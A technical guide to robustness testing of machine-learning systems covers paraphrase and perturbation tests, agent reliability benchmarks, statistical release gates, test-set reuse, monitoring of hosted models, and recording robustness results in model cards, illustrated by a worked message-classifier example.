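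Categories are harder to alter because there is no small step from one to the next. Changing the season from summer to winter while the temperature stays at 30 degrees creates a day that may never occur. Prakash R and colleagues generally advise against altering categories and, when a team has to, allow only combinations that appear in the training data. This keeps the test realistic, but the test then cannot show what happens when a new kind of customer applies for a loan.

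### Rewording the question

People can ask a language model the same thing in many ways, so testers often use paraphrases as perturbations. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic filters removed those that were too close to the original wording or might have changed the question's meaning. The models answered with random sampling switched off, so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

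Rewording the questions usually changed accuracy by no more than 5 points but changed many individual results, so a team that looked only at accuracy would miss the instability. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right, and taking its most common result across all wordings of each question gave 38.4%. But the most common result differed from the original one for 13.9% of the questions, and the model produced at least two different results for 29.7%.

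These changes also include switches between a wrong answer and no answer, because the graders labelled responses to the factual questions correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, was right on only 1.1% of the SimpleQA questions but gave mixed results on 47.2%. Most of those mixed results were almost certainly switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

Faghih and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. This is probably the figure a customer would care about, but it can't rise as the tester adds wordings, so a requirement based on it has to specify how many wordings to test. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates it reports may not apply to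 newer ones.

Some apparent failures come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the sensitivity to wording came from rigid scoring methods, which can reject a correct answer because it uses a synonym. When another language model judged the answers, the score differences between templates shrank substantially.

This does not invalidate the paraphrase results, because Faghih and colleagues changed the questions themselves, not just the template around them, and treated equivalent answers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. But a team whose scores drop sharply after rewording should read a sample of the supposed failures before attributing the drop to the model.

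Reworded prompts can also leave overall behaviour unchanged. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of what language models choose to deal with first, found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 reworded prompts. These were overall rates, so individual answers could still have changed in both directions.

### Repeated runs and failing tools

An AI agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time, even though nothing has changed. A tester who runs it once before and once after a perturbation therefore cannot tell whether the perturbation made the difference. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every unchanged task five times. They score consistency on one task as

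(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the score only makes sense next to a success rate.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. The robustness score for each kind of change is

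min(accuracy with the change / accuracy without it, 1).

Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Rewording lowered performance much more for some models than for others, but most models performed almost as well with tool failures and format changes as under normal conditions.

Other benchmarks contradict that last result. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports sharp drops in performance across 15,456 altered test cases, especially when the tools' outputs were changed. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), almost every model did substantially worse when its tools malfunctioned, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had completed 77% of the tasks under normal conditions. Prompts warning the agents about possible failures improved results by 1.5% to 20.8%.

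The kind of failure probably explains much of the disagreement. After a timeout, an agent usually gets an error message and can try again. If a tool returns a wrong price or half a list, the agent may have no sign that anything went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes represent only some of what agents encounter in practice. A company that wants to test its own agent could look in its logs for actual tool failures.

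*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, applying one change at a time. It measures relative loss, so a fall from 64% to 50% counts as a loss of about 22%, not 14 points. The average loss was 21.8% on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. Two models both scored 64.0% on the unchanged tasks of one benchmark, but one lost almost three times as much as the other under perturbation. Rankings also changed between benchmarks, with Kimi-K3 the most robust model on one and only average on the other. A published ranking is therefore a weak guide to how a model will handle a company's own tasks.

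*AgentPerturb* attributes any difference in an agent's results between a task and its altered version to the alteration. Given how much agents' results vary between identical runs, some of those differences could be due to chance. Running the unchanged tasks several times would show how often results differ by chance.

Testers also have to decide what counts as the same result, since an agent can book the same flight through different steps. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, checks the final state of the system, such as whether the reservation is confirmed and has the right passenger's name. The benchmark combines rewording, tool failures and repeated runs, and uses the measure

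pass^*k* = P(all *k* runs succeed).

If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. For a company that will run the same booking task thousands of times, the chance of succeeding on several runs in a row may be a better basis for a requirement than the success rate of a single run.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the tasks and added distracting details and corrections. The study used older models and only 20 tasks, with two runs in each condition, so its design is more useful than its results.

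### Do the tests resemble real use?

A program that swaps neighbouring letters turns "thanks" into "thakns", a typo people make. But people also leave out words, choose the wrong autocorrect suggestion and write in fragments, and a model that handles swapped letters well might handle fragments badly. Ribeiro and colleagues cite small scale and a lack of resemblance to real data as known drawbacks of purpose-built test sets. To address these, they combine template sentences with perturbations of real text, so at least the perturbed examples start from natural text.

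Faghih and colleagues argue that carefully checked paraphrases understate the problem, because real users' wording varies more. This is plausible, but they did not compare their paraphrases with questions from real users.

The message company could test its classifier on real typing errors instead of artificial ones. Staff could take several hundred messages that contain errors and correct them by hand. The team would then run the classifier on both versions and calculate how much worse it performs on the originals. This takes more work than using a program that swaps letters, but the errors would come from the company's own inbox.

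Human checks can catch some of the perturbations that alter the correct answer. Faghih and colleagues had people judge whether both questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked exactly the same thing, and agreement that they did ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. The remaining 2% to 8% could explain part of the small changes in accuracy, but could hardly explain mixed results on 29.7% of questions. Stricter checks by several judges did not change the conclusions.

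*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses reworded prompts to test language models that grade other models' work. Three annotators rated how far the reworded prompts asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, so some of the inconsistency that the study found may come from real differences between the prompts. A team can instead discard doubtful examples. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* kept 262 of 285 prompts after removing any rewrite that either of two judges rejected.

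In mathematics, a program can recalculate the answer when a problem's numbers change. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, are turning 180 competition problems into templates. One problem gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for the length of another segment. The template replaces the side lengths with variables, sets limits that keep the problem valid, and includes code that calculates the new answer. Testers can then create any number of variants with correct answers. This method only works where code can compute the answer, so it would not help to decide whether a reworded complaint is still urgent.

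The original answers can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of a benchmark's 50 airline customer service tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Even a realistic suite with correct answers covers only what its writers thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a model can pass their simple fairness tests without being fair, and the same applies to robustness. Asking several people to write tests separately should help. Together, the participants who had the list of capabilities came up with nearly all of the minimum functionality tests that Ribeiro and colleagues had written for that model, and some that the researchers had not considered. The Microsoft team also added ideas, such as hashtags with no spaces between words ("#IHateYou").

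Tests built from past failures can miss similar failures. Before the Microsoft team tried CheckList, it fixed bugs that it or its customers found and added new examples to its benchmarks. It also had a separate benchmark for negation. Even so, its service failed every CheckList sentence in which the negation came at the end. A team that adds a customer's misread message to its tests should therefore also write a template around it, to check whether similar sentences fail in the same way.

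## Running robustness tests before release and after changes

A robustness result applies only to the version the team tested. If the message company retrains its classifier on last month's messages or updates its spelling corrector, the old result may no longer hold, even if nobody meant to change how the system handles typing errors.

Software teams use continuous integration, in which a server rebuilds the program and runs a fixed set of tests whenever a programmer submits a change to the shared code. A release gate is a test in this pipeline that a version must pass before the team deploys it. Conventional software tests usually have a clear outcome, because a function either returns the right value or doesn't. A machine learning test estimates a rate from a sample, so an unlucky sample can block a good model or let a bad one through. One participant in *Continuous Integration Practices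 in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), a study of practitioners' views, said that best practices are less defined for machine learning than for other software.

### From a change to a decision

Any change to the data, the code or the model should start the tests. For the message company, that includes retraining the classifier, upgrading a software library and adding a product name to the corrector's dictionary. The pipeline builds the whole system, because the claim covers the corrector as well as the classifier. It then runs the system on the test messages with and without typing errors, calculates the accuracy drop and its interval, and compares both with the agreed 5-point limit.

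*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents an early system for this kind of pipeline. The software compares the limit with an interval for the drop. If the limit is 5 points, the result is true when the whole interval is below 5, meaning the version meets the requirement, false when the whole interval is above 5, and unknown when 5 lies inside the interval. The user decides beforehand whether "unknown" counts as a pass or a fail. A team could also send these cases to a person, who might order a larger test but should not be able to relax the limit.

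In practice, people make many of these decisions. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is a longer account of the 18 interviews behind *Operationalizing Machine Learning*. The researchers had expected that teams could automate evaluation and deployment. The engineers they interviewed retrained models automatically, but reviewed the results themselves and decided when a version could move to the next stage.

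Ten of the 18 described releasing a version in stages, usually one to four. A new version might go to test machines first, then to a small share of customers, then to everyone. Some teams include a shadow stage, in which the new version makes predictions on live inputs but users don't see those predictions. The message company could let a new classifier label real messages for a week while staff worked from the old classifier's labels. This would test the new classifier on real typing errors at no risk to customers. A shadow stage can't show how people would react to the new predictions, which matters for systems such as recommenders that learn from what users click.

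A gate also requires everyone to run the same test. Seven engineers recalled bugs that arose because colleagues evaluated models differently, and on one team each engineer had a slightly altered copy of the main evaluation code. Another engineer's organisation had standardised its evaluation and accepted slower releases: "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad."

These interviews took place in 2021 and 2022 and covered evaluation in general. They show that some companies have gates to which a team could add robustness tests, but not how many companies have added them. One engineer's team did something similar by hand, posing as rude customers to see whether its chatbot would swear back.

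### Quick tests and costly tests

A test that runs on every change has to be fast and use few resources. Tests on slices of existing data and invariance tests on unlabelled messages meet both requirements. Attacks, tests on messages that staff correct by hand, and repeated runs of an AI agent take more resources, so they fit better before a release.

The message company might run 200 fixed messages through the system after every change. At the error rates in the worked example below, the 95% interval for the drop would extend about 3.6 points either side of the estimate. That is far too wide to check a 5-point limit, but the test would still reveal a broken corrector that had pushed the drop to 20 points. The company would therefore use this quick test to reject bad changes early and the full test to decide whether to approve a change.

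Rejecting weak ideas early saves a lot of time where releases are slow. At one company in the interviews, trying out a new idea from start to finish took more than three months. Engineers there and elsewhere tried to drop weak ideas before the later stages.

The quick tests tend to accumulate. *Robustness Gym* advises teams to keep earlier evaluations as regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one could. After a year or two, the full set may take too long to run on every change. *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* recommends prioritising tests, which for the message company could mean running the typing-error tests first whenever someone edits the corrector.

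### The message classifier at the gate

Suppose version 2.0 of the message classifier reaches the full test. The team runs it on 2,000 messages, first without typing errors and then with them. The table shows how many messages the classifier labels correctly each time.

| | Right with errors | Wrong with errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without errors | 1,730 | 110 | 1,840 |
| Wrong without errors | 30 | 130 | 160 |
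| Total | 1,760 | 240 | 2,000 |

Accuracy falls from 92.0% to 88.0%. The messages that are right both times or wrong both times cancel out, so the drop depends only on the 110 that became wrong and the 30 that became right:

drop = (110 − 30) / 2,000 = 4.0 percentage points.

A different sample of messages would give a slightly different drop. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary between samples. Because both results come from the same messages, the team should use the formula for paired data. With *b* messages going from right to wrong, *c* going from wrong to right and *n* messages in all, it is

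SE = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n* = √(140 − 3.2) / 2,000 ≈ 0.58 percentage points.

The two-sided 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 2.85 to 5.15 points. The measured drop is under 5 points, but the upper end of the interval is above 5, so the version fails the agreed rule and the gate blocks it. If the team had wrongly treated the two runs as separate samples, the standard error would have been 0.95 points and the interval would have run from about 2.1 to 5.9.

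Version 2.0 stays blocked because the team had to choose its rule before the test, and it specified the two-sided interval in its claim. The version would pass with a one-sided bound, which is 4.0 + 1.645 × 0.58, or about 4.96 points. Someone on the team may argue that this bound makes more sense because the company only cares whether the drop is too large. Either rule is defensible. A version whose true drop is exactly 5 points would pass the two-sided rule about 2.5% of the time and the one-sided rule about 5% of the time.

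The team can ask for a larger test. If the same rates held, about 2,630 messages would bring the upper end of the interval below 5 points. But if the true drop is 4.0 points, a new sample of that size will show a larger drop about half the time, and the version will fail again. The team would need about 5,400 messages for an 80% chance of passing. It should also fix the number in advance and collect a new set of messages, because adding 630 to the original 2,000 and retesting would give the version a second chance that the 95% figure does not account for.

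The company can run a larger test without labelling thousands more messages. A message that gets the same answer from the classifier with and without errors can't affect the drop in accuracy, so staff need to judge only the messages whose answer changes. That was 140 out of 2,000 here and would be about 380 out of 5,400. Renggli and colleagues use the same method to compare an old model with a new one. The company would still need a random sample of labelled messages to check accuracy without errors.

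### False alarms from testing many slices

The company may also want to know whether the classifier does worse on long messages, messages about refunds or messages sent from phones. Testing each extra slice adds another chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong, so 172 such tests will raise 172 × 0.05 = 8.6 false alarms on average.

In the *Robustness Gym* trial at Salesforce, performance fell significantly on 12 of 172 subpopulations. If each result came from a test at the 5% level and the subpopulations were independent, a model with no weak spots would still show 12 or more significant drops about 15% of the time. Some of the 12 drops were probably real, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

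The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level, here 0.05, by the number of tests. With 172 tests, a slice would count as worse only if its p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme when nothing is wrong, was below 0.0003. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

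In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) compared actively maintained software projects with inactive ones on 12 features, such as the number of contributors. Nine features had a p-value below 0.05, but only six of these differences remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. The sixth smallest p-value, 0.0067, was below its limit of 0.05/7 = 0.0071, while the seventh, 0.0184, was above its limit of 0.05/6 = 0.0083.

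The stricter level used in correction also makes real weaknesses harder to detect, particularly in small slices. The message company could use the uncorrected alarms to list suspect slices, then test only those slices on new messages, correcting for the number on the list. With 12 suspect slices, the simple correction gives a level of about 0.004 instead of 0.0003.

A gate that requires every slice to meet its own limit has the opposite problem, because it can reject a good model by chance. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing on each of 20 independent slices, it has only a 12% chance of passing on all of them. A release gate works better if the team picks a few large slices in advance, choosing those where failures would do the most harm.

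### Using the same test set repeatedly

Suppose the company's developers never see the 2,000 test messages but learn whether each version passes. They try 30 versions, keeping the changes that pass and dropping the ones that fail. Some changes will pass only because they happen to suit these messages. This gradually fits the system to the test, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of how well the system will handle the inbox.

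Renggli and colleagues work out how large a test set has to be to withstand this. To estimate one model's accuracy to within a margin ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, a standard bound requires

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

labelled examples. If the team tests *H* models and hides the results from the developers, it replaces δ with δ/*H*. If the developers learn each result, their next model can depend on every pass and fail so far. There are 2^*H* possible sequences of *H* results, so the guarantee has to cover all of them and δ becomes δ/2^*H*. The table gives the sizes for a margin of one percentage point and a 0.01% chance of error.

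| Situation | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|
| One model | about 46,000 |
| 32 models, results hidden from developers | about 63,000 |
| 32 models, developers learn each result | about 157,000 |
| 32 models, a new test set for each | about 2 million |

The cost depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of 5 points, 32 models with full feedback need only 6,279 examples.

The ease.ml/ci software uses the test condition to calculate how large the test set must be, and warns the team when it has used a set too often. The team then supplies a new set and can give the old one to the developers to practise on. The software also offers a compromise in which developers learn about failures, but the team must retire the test set after the first pass. This needs no more examples than hiding the results, although the team may have to replace the set sooner.

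One of several shortcuts for reducing the labelling applies when a new model differs from the old one on at most 10% of predictions. People then have to label only the examples on which the two disagree. For a one-point margin, this requires 2,188 labels per new version, or about three hours' work at five seconds each. Deciding whether a customer's complaint is urgent may take longer than that.

Renggli and colleagues tried the method on eight successive versions of a model that a developer had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in text. The basic calculation required 44,268 test examples, but with the shortcuts the competition's 5,509 were enough for a margin of about two points. Under all three conditions they tried, the method kept the seventh version instead of replacing it with the eighth, which agreed with the scores on the test data.

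This was a replay after the competition had ended, so it can't show whether a team working under such a gate would release better models. The software also handles only accuracy and the differences between an old and a new model, so users can't specify a drop in accuracy between unchanged and perturbed inputs. The message company could still use it to check that each new version does at least as well as the last on messages with typing errors.

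Many teams avoid a worn-out test set by changing it constantly. Ten of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described adding live failures to their test data. At one company, three people reviewed a queue of failed predictions each week, and analysts then collected more examples like them. This keeps the tests relevant, but scores from different months are no longer comparable, because a fall may come from harder examples. Teams can still compare the old and new versions by running both on the current set. A collection of past failures is also not a random sample of the inbox, so the message company would need to keep it separate from the messages it uses to judge the 5-point claim.

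### Monitoring and when to test again

After release, the inputs can change while the system stays the same. The message company's claim covers typing errors at the rates found in its inbox. If the company launches a phone app and customers start making twice as many errors, the old test no longer supports the claim. The company could count errors in a small sample of messages each week and repeat the full test when the rate moves outside the range it tested. It could also track the share of words the corrector doesn't recognise and the number of labels that staff change by hand.

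Monitoring accuracy directly is harder because the correct answers often arrive late. One engineer in the interviews waited at least two weeks for them and sometimes never got them. Teams therefore also monitor the inputs and predictions, checking, for example, whether a column has missing values or a number falls outside its normal range.

These checks produce many false alarms. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and another described colleagues being bombarded with them. A third said nobody knew where to set the thresholds. As with the 172 slices, a team that puts an alert on every column will get some alerts by chance. A robustness claim can give the team a clear reason to set a few thresholds at the limits of the conditions it tested.

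The engineers worried more about sudden faults, such as missing or corrupted values, than about slow changes in the data, because they expected frequent retraining to deal with slow changes. They retrained anywhere from hourly to every few months, and none reported a scientific basis for the schedule. One team started a new training run every three to four hours because that was how long training took.

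Retraining changes the model, so it should trigger the gate like any other change. A team that retrains daily and sees the result each time would use its test set 32 times in about a month, enough to exhaust a set of the size that Renggli and colleagues calculate. Hiding routine results from the developers would allow a smaller set, but someone would still have to replace it every month.

When a model fails in use, engineers often add a rule instead of retraining it. These emergency repairs need tests as well, because each one alters how the whole system responds to unusual input. Shankar and colleagues describe a system that kept failing to recognise the Egyptian president because people spell his name in many ways, until an engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. Such rules accumulate, and one engineer considered it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved.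 Five engineers also kept an older or simpler model to switch to when the main one failed. If the message company does this, its fallback model should pass the typing-error test before anyone needs it.

### Models that change behind a provider's interface

Suppose the message company replaces its classifier with a language model that an outside provider hosts. The provider can change the model without anyone at the company submitting a change, so nothing triggers the pipeline.

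Some of these changes are announced. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a model name, "chat-latest", that always points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI moved it to a new version on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, and each time recommended other models for products. A company can avoid such changes by version pinning, which means requesting one fixed version by name. Apidog's copy of OpenAI's interface documentation recommends pinning together with the company's own evaluations. It also classifies a change in how a model responds to prompts between versions as backwards-compatible. A new version could therefore invalidate the company's robustness claim even if the provider doesn't consider it a breaking change.

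Pinning a model does not prevent every change to it. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models received images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. Any image robustness results obtained in those first three days were out of date.

Providers also retire old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* explains that notice periods give customers time to test a replacement, but preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. A company that needs a month to collect and label test messages would have to prepare them before it arrives.

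Other changes are unannounced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, which can shift even when the visible answer doesn't. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose users might expect them to stay the same. The researchers had no inside information to confirm the changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it made changes regularly.

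Some interfaces, including GPT-6 Astra's, don't return these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only ordinary answers. It searches for prompts where two or more next words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model visibly shifts its answers. The researchers ran it on 131 endpoints and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. However, it works best when users can reduce the randomness of the answers, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow either.

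*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead proposes one fixed set of prompts for all models, because the finely balanced prompts may stop working after a change. It also addresses the false alarms that repeated testing causes. Hourly tests at the 5% level would raise about 144 false alarms in four months on an endpoint that never changed. The paper's method accumulates evidence over time in a way that lets users check the result at any moment without increasing the false alarm rate.

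All three methods detect that a model has changed, but the change may not affect how the model handles typing errors. The message company could run a quick check every day and run the full test whenever the check detects a change. It should also run the full test on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, in case the quick check misses something.

### Test tools that nobody maintains

The pipeline also depends on the software that runs the tests. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues examined 28 open-source robustness tools, 11 from an earlier comparison and 17 chosen from 334 GitHub search results. They counted a tool as inactive if nobody had changed its main code in the previous 180 days. On 21 January 2026, 5 tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it.

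The inactive tools include *Robustness Gym*, last changed in 2021, and CleverHans, a library of adversarial attacks that had more GitHub stars than any other tool in the study. Popularity is therefore not a reliable sign that someone will fix a tool when it breaks.

The median time from a tool's first code change to inactivity was 40.6 months, though the paper also gives 34.7 months in one place. The two figures differ by almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably measures the time to the last change and the higher one the time to the end of the waiting period. Either way, half of the tools became inactive within about three and a half years, which is shorter than the life of many products.

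An inactive tool may still be usable. A small tool that does one job may need no further changes, and some work happens outside the main code on GitHub. The risk is that a new version of another library stops the tool from running or, worse, changes its results without an error message. A team can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of the exact version it uses, along with the libraries the tool needs. It can also run the gate now and then on a model it knows to be bad, because a pass would mean something is wrong with the test.

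Most of the 28 tools deal only with adversarial attacks, so they would be of limited use to the message company. A program that inserts typing errors at a set rate is short, and writing one may be less work than keeping an abandoned toolkit running.

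## Recording robustness in model cards, datasheets and evaluation reports

Version 2.0 of the message classifier lost 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on messages with typing errors, and the release gate blocked it because the interval around that figure reached 5.15. A colleague who joins next year, or another company that wants to license the classifier, will know this only if the team wrote it down.

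### Where robustness fits in a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages with nine sections. Most of the sections have room for part of a robustness result, though none is specifically about robustness.

The model details include the version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can connect a known fault to the right version. The intended use section names the tasks and users the developers had in mind and the uses they advise against. One of the paper's examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). The message team would list its exclusions here, such as other languages and transcribed phone calls.

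The factors section of a model card is the most useful one for robustness. It covers groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environmental conditions such as dim light. Developers first list the factors likely to affect performance (relevant factors), then those they report results for (evaluation factors). If the two lists differ, they explain why.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card's relevant factors include camera type, lens type, lighting and humidity, but its evaluation factors are only age and gender, because no public set of smile photographs had labels for the others. Because the card lists both sets of factors, readers can see that it has no results for poor light, a gap that a table of scores alone would not have revealed.

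The metrics section explains which measures the developers chose, where they set any decision threshold and how they estimated uncertainty. For the message classifier, the section would give the accuracy drop, the score above which a message counts as urgent, and the method for the 95% interval.

The evaluation data section describes the test sets and how the developers prepared them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend including difficult cases as well as typical ones. For example, the developers of a model for use in one workplace could also test it on children, elderly people and others who don't work there. This section would also describe the messages with typing errors. The training data section should contain the same details where possible, and could show whether the classifier was trained on misspelled messages.

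The quantitative analyses give results for each factor and for combinations of factors, such as long messages sent from phones, with confidence intervals where possible. The ethical considerations cover the likelihood and size of possible harms, such as the harm to a customer when the classifier misses an urgent message. The last section, caveats and recommendations, lists further tests that the results suggest and groups missing from the test data.

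This structure works better for slices than for perturbations. A slice needs only its own row in the results, while a perturbation result also needs the score on the unchanged inputs, the severity of the change and the program that made it. The card has no prompts for these. It also has no prompt for an acceptance criterion, so a reader of the classifier's card could see a drop of 4.0 points without learning that the version had failed.

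The second sample card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" covers two versions of a model that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that each release needs an updated card. They also accept that a card's reliability depends on the reliability of the people who write it.

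### What datasheets and FactSheets ask

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced the datasheet, which shows what conditions a dataset covers but not how a model performs under them. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM, includes more direct questions about robustness. A FactSheet is a supplier's statement about a complete AI service, which may combine several models. This suits the message company, whose claim covers both the spelling corrector and the classifier.

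| Document | Question | Possible answer from the message company |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | "Over what timeframe was the data collected?" | March to August 2026, before the phone app |
| Datasheet | "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" | About 2 typing errors per 100 characters |
| Datasheet | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | Testing on languages other than English |
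| FactSheet | "What is the expected performance on unseen data or data with different distributions?" | Accuracy falls by 4.0 points with typing errors |
| FactSheet | "How is the service tested and monitored for model or performance drift over time?" | Weekly count of typing errors in a sample |
| FactSheet | "Was the service checked for robustness against adversarial attacks?" | No |

The datasheet also has questions about cleaning and labelling. These matter because someone might have corrected the spelling in the training messages to make them easier to read. The dataset would then no longer cover typing errors, even though it came from an inbox full of them.

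Under the FactSheet proposal, suppliers can add results but not remove them, and every change to the service requires a new version of the document. A supplier therefore could not delete a failed result for version 2.0 after a later version passed.

### Why an open text box is not enough

Arnold and colleagues include a sample FactSheet for a fictitious fingerprint service. The answer about different data begins, "Data from different types of sensors will result in extremely poor performance." This is a useful warning to a customer with another type of sensor, but the customer can't tell how poor the performance would be, which sensors the supplier means, or whether anyone ran a test. The answer about monitoring for drift is just "Proprietary".

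Free text is also hard to search and compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section names in the model cards it analysed. Information about evaluation appeared under 52 names and information about usage under 97. Someone comparing ten classifiers would have to read all ten cards in full to find out which developers had tested their models on typing errors.

Another problem is that omissions are ambiguous. If a model card doesn't mention typing errors, the developers may have tested the model on them and found no problem, found a problem and left it out, or never considered them. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a reporting guideline for research in health economics, addresses this by asking authors to report whether they tested robustness and, if not, why.

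Other proposals are more specific. *Position* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards" that require results for each slice and the settings used to generate a language model's answers. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends that cards disclose robustness assumptions, known failures and the changes in data that should trigger a new evaluation.

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) comes closest to a standard format for robustness results. Its software tests models that detect epileptic seizures in EEGs, which are scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The model card template includes the test recordings, the kinds and severities of the changes made to them, the scores on unchanged recordings and the range of scores for each category of change. After every run, the software also adds a row with the exact settings to a results file, and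 users are not supposed to edit the scores by hand.

The ranges on the card can be misleading, though, because the card's author averages the lowest scores from all the experiments in each category, then averages the highest. In a demonstration with one detector, the environment category consisted of seven kinds of change to the recording equipment or its settings. The detector found 57% of seizures in unchanged recordings, between 54% and 61% under six of the changes, and none under the seventh, which blanked out two electrodes.

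If each kind of change counted as one experiment, the card would show a range of about 49% to 50%. No experiment produced a score in that range, and the total failure would not appear on the card. A score of exactly zero might also come from a fault in the test, which is another reason to show it separately. The results file shows the zero, so a reader with both documents could find the failure.

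### The same model under different test conditions

The demonstration also shows why scores on unchanged and changed inputs should come from the same test. The detector's developers had reported that it found 71% of seizures in a standard collection of recordings. When Mohammadi and Zarei ran the same model on that collection with their own software, it found 57%. A team that compared its perturbed results with the published figure would have wrongly counted this 14-point difference as an effect of the perturbations. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, advises reporting both scores under the same protocol, then breaking the results down by perturbation and severity.

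The harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and handles its replies, can also affect the score. For example, a language model might complete 60% of a set of long tasks on one harness and 97% on another that gives the model a summary of its earlier steps.

If a team ran the unchanged tasks on the second harness and the perturbed tasks on the first, it could record a 37-point drop that the perturbation did not cause. A reader could not detect the mistake from a record that gives only the model's name and its scores.

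### A robustness entry

The entry below combines these proposals with the parts of a robustness claim. It is not an existing standard and has not been tested in a trial. The example continues the message classifier's failed test, with invented details in place of the team's own.

| Field | Entry for the message classifier |
|---|---|
| Claim | For English messages with typing errors of the kinds and at the rates found in the inbox, accuracy is at most 5 points lower than without the errors. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is also below 5 points. |
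| System version | Classifier 2.0 with spelling corrector 3.4 |
| Test data | 2,000 random messages from March to August 2026, with the original errors corrected by staff. No overlap with the training data. First use of this test set. |
| Changes and severity | Swapped letters, missing letters and missing spaces, at 2 errors per 100 characters, the average in a sample of 500 inbox messages |
| Tool version and settings | In-house typing-error program 1.2, random seed 7. The classifier marks a message as urgent at a score of 0.5 or more. |
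| Result | Accuracy 92.0% without errors and 88.0% with them. Drop 4.0 points, 95% interval 2.85 to 5.15. Failed, because the upper end is not below 5. Release blocked. |
| Failed slices | Messages that name a product (300 messages): drop 11.0 points, 95% interval 6.8 to 15.2. One of four slices chosen before the test. |
| Untested conditions | Autocorrect mistakes, higher error rates, other languages, transcribed calls, deliberate misspellings |
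| Date of test | 14 September 2026 |
| Retest when | Anyone changes the classifier, the corrector or a software library they use; the weekly error rate rises clearly above 2 per 100 characters; or the company accepts messages from a new source |

The failed slice helps the team narrow down the cause, because the drop was only about 2.8 points on the 1,700 messages that don't name a product. The corrector may be turning misspelled product names into ordinary words. If so, the team may not need to retrain the classifier. The entry also gives the number of slices so that readers can allow for false alarms.

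The untested conditions include autocorrect mistakes, which the team's program doesn't produce. The claim covers the kinds of typing error found in the inbox, and these include autocorrect mistakes from customers who write on phones. Even if version 2.0 had passed, the result would have supported only part of the claim. The team should either add autocorrect mistakes to the test or exclude them from the claim.

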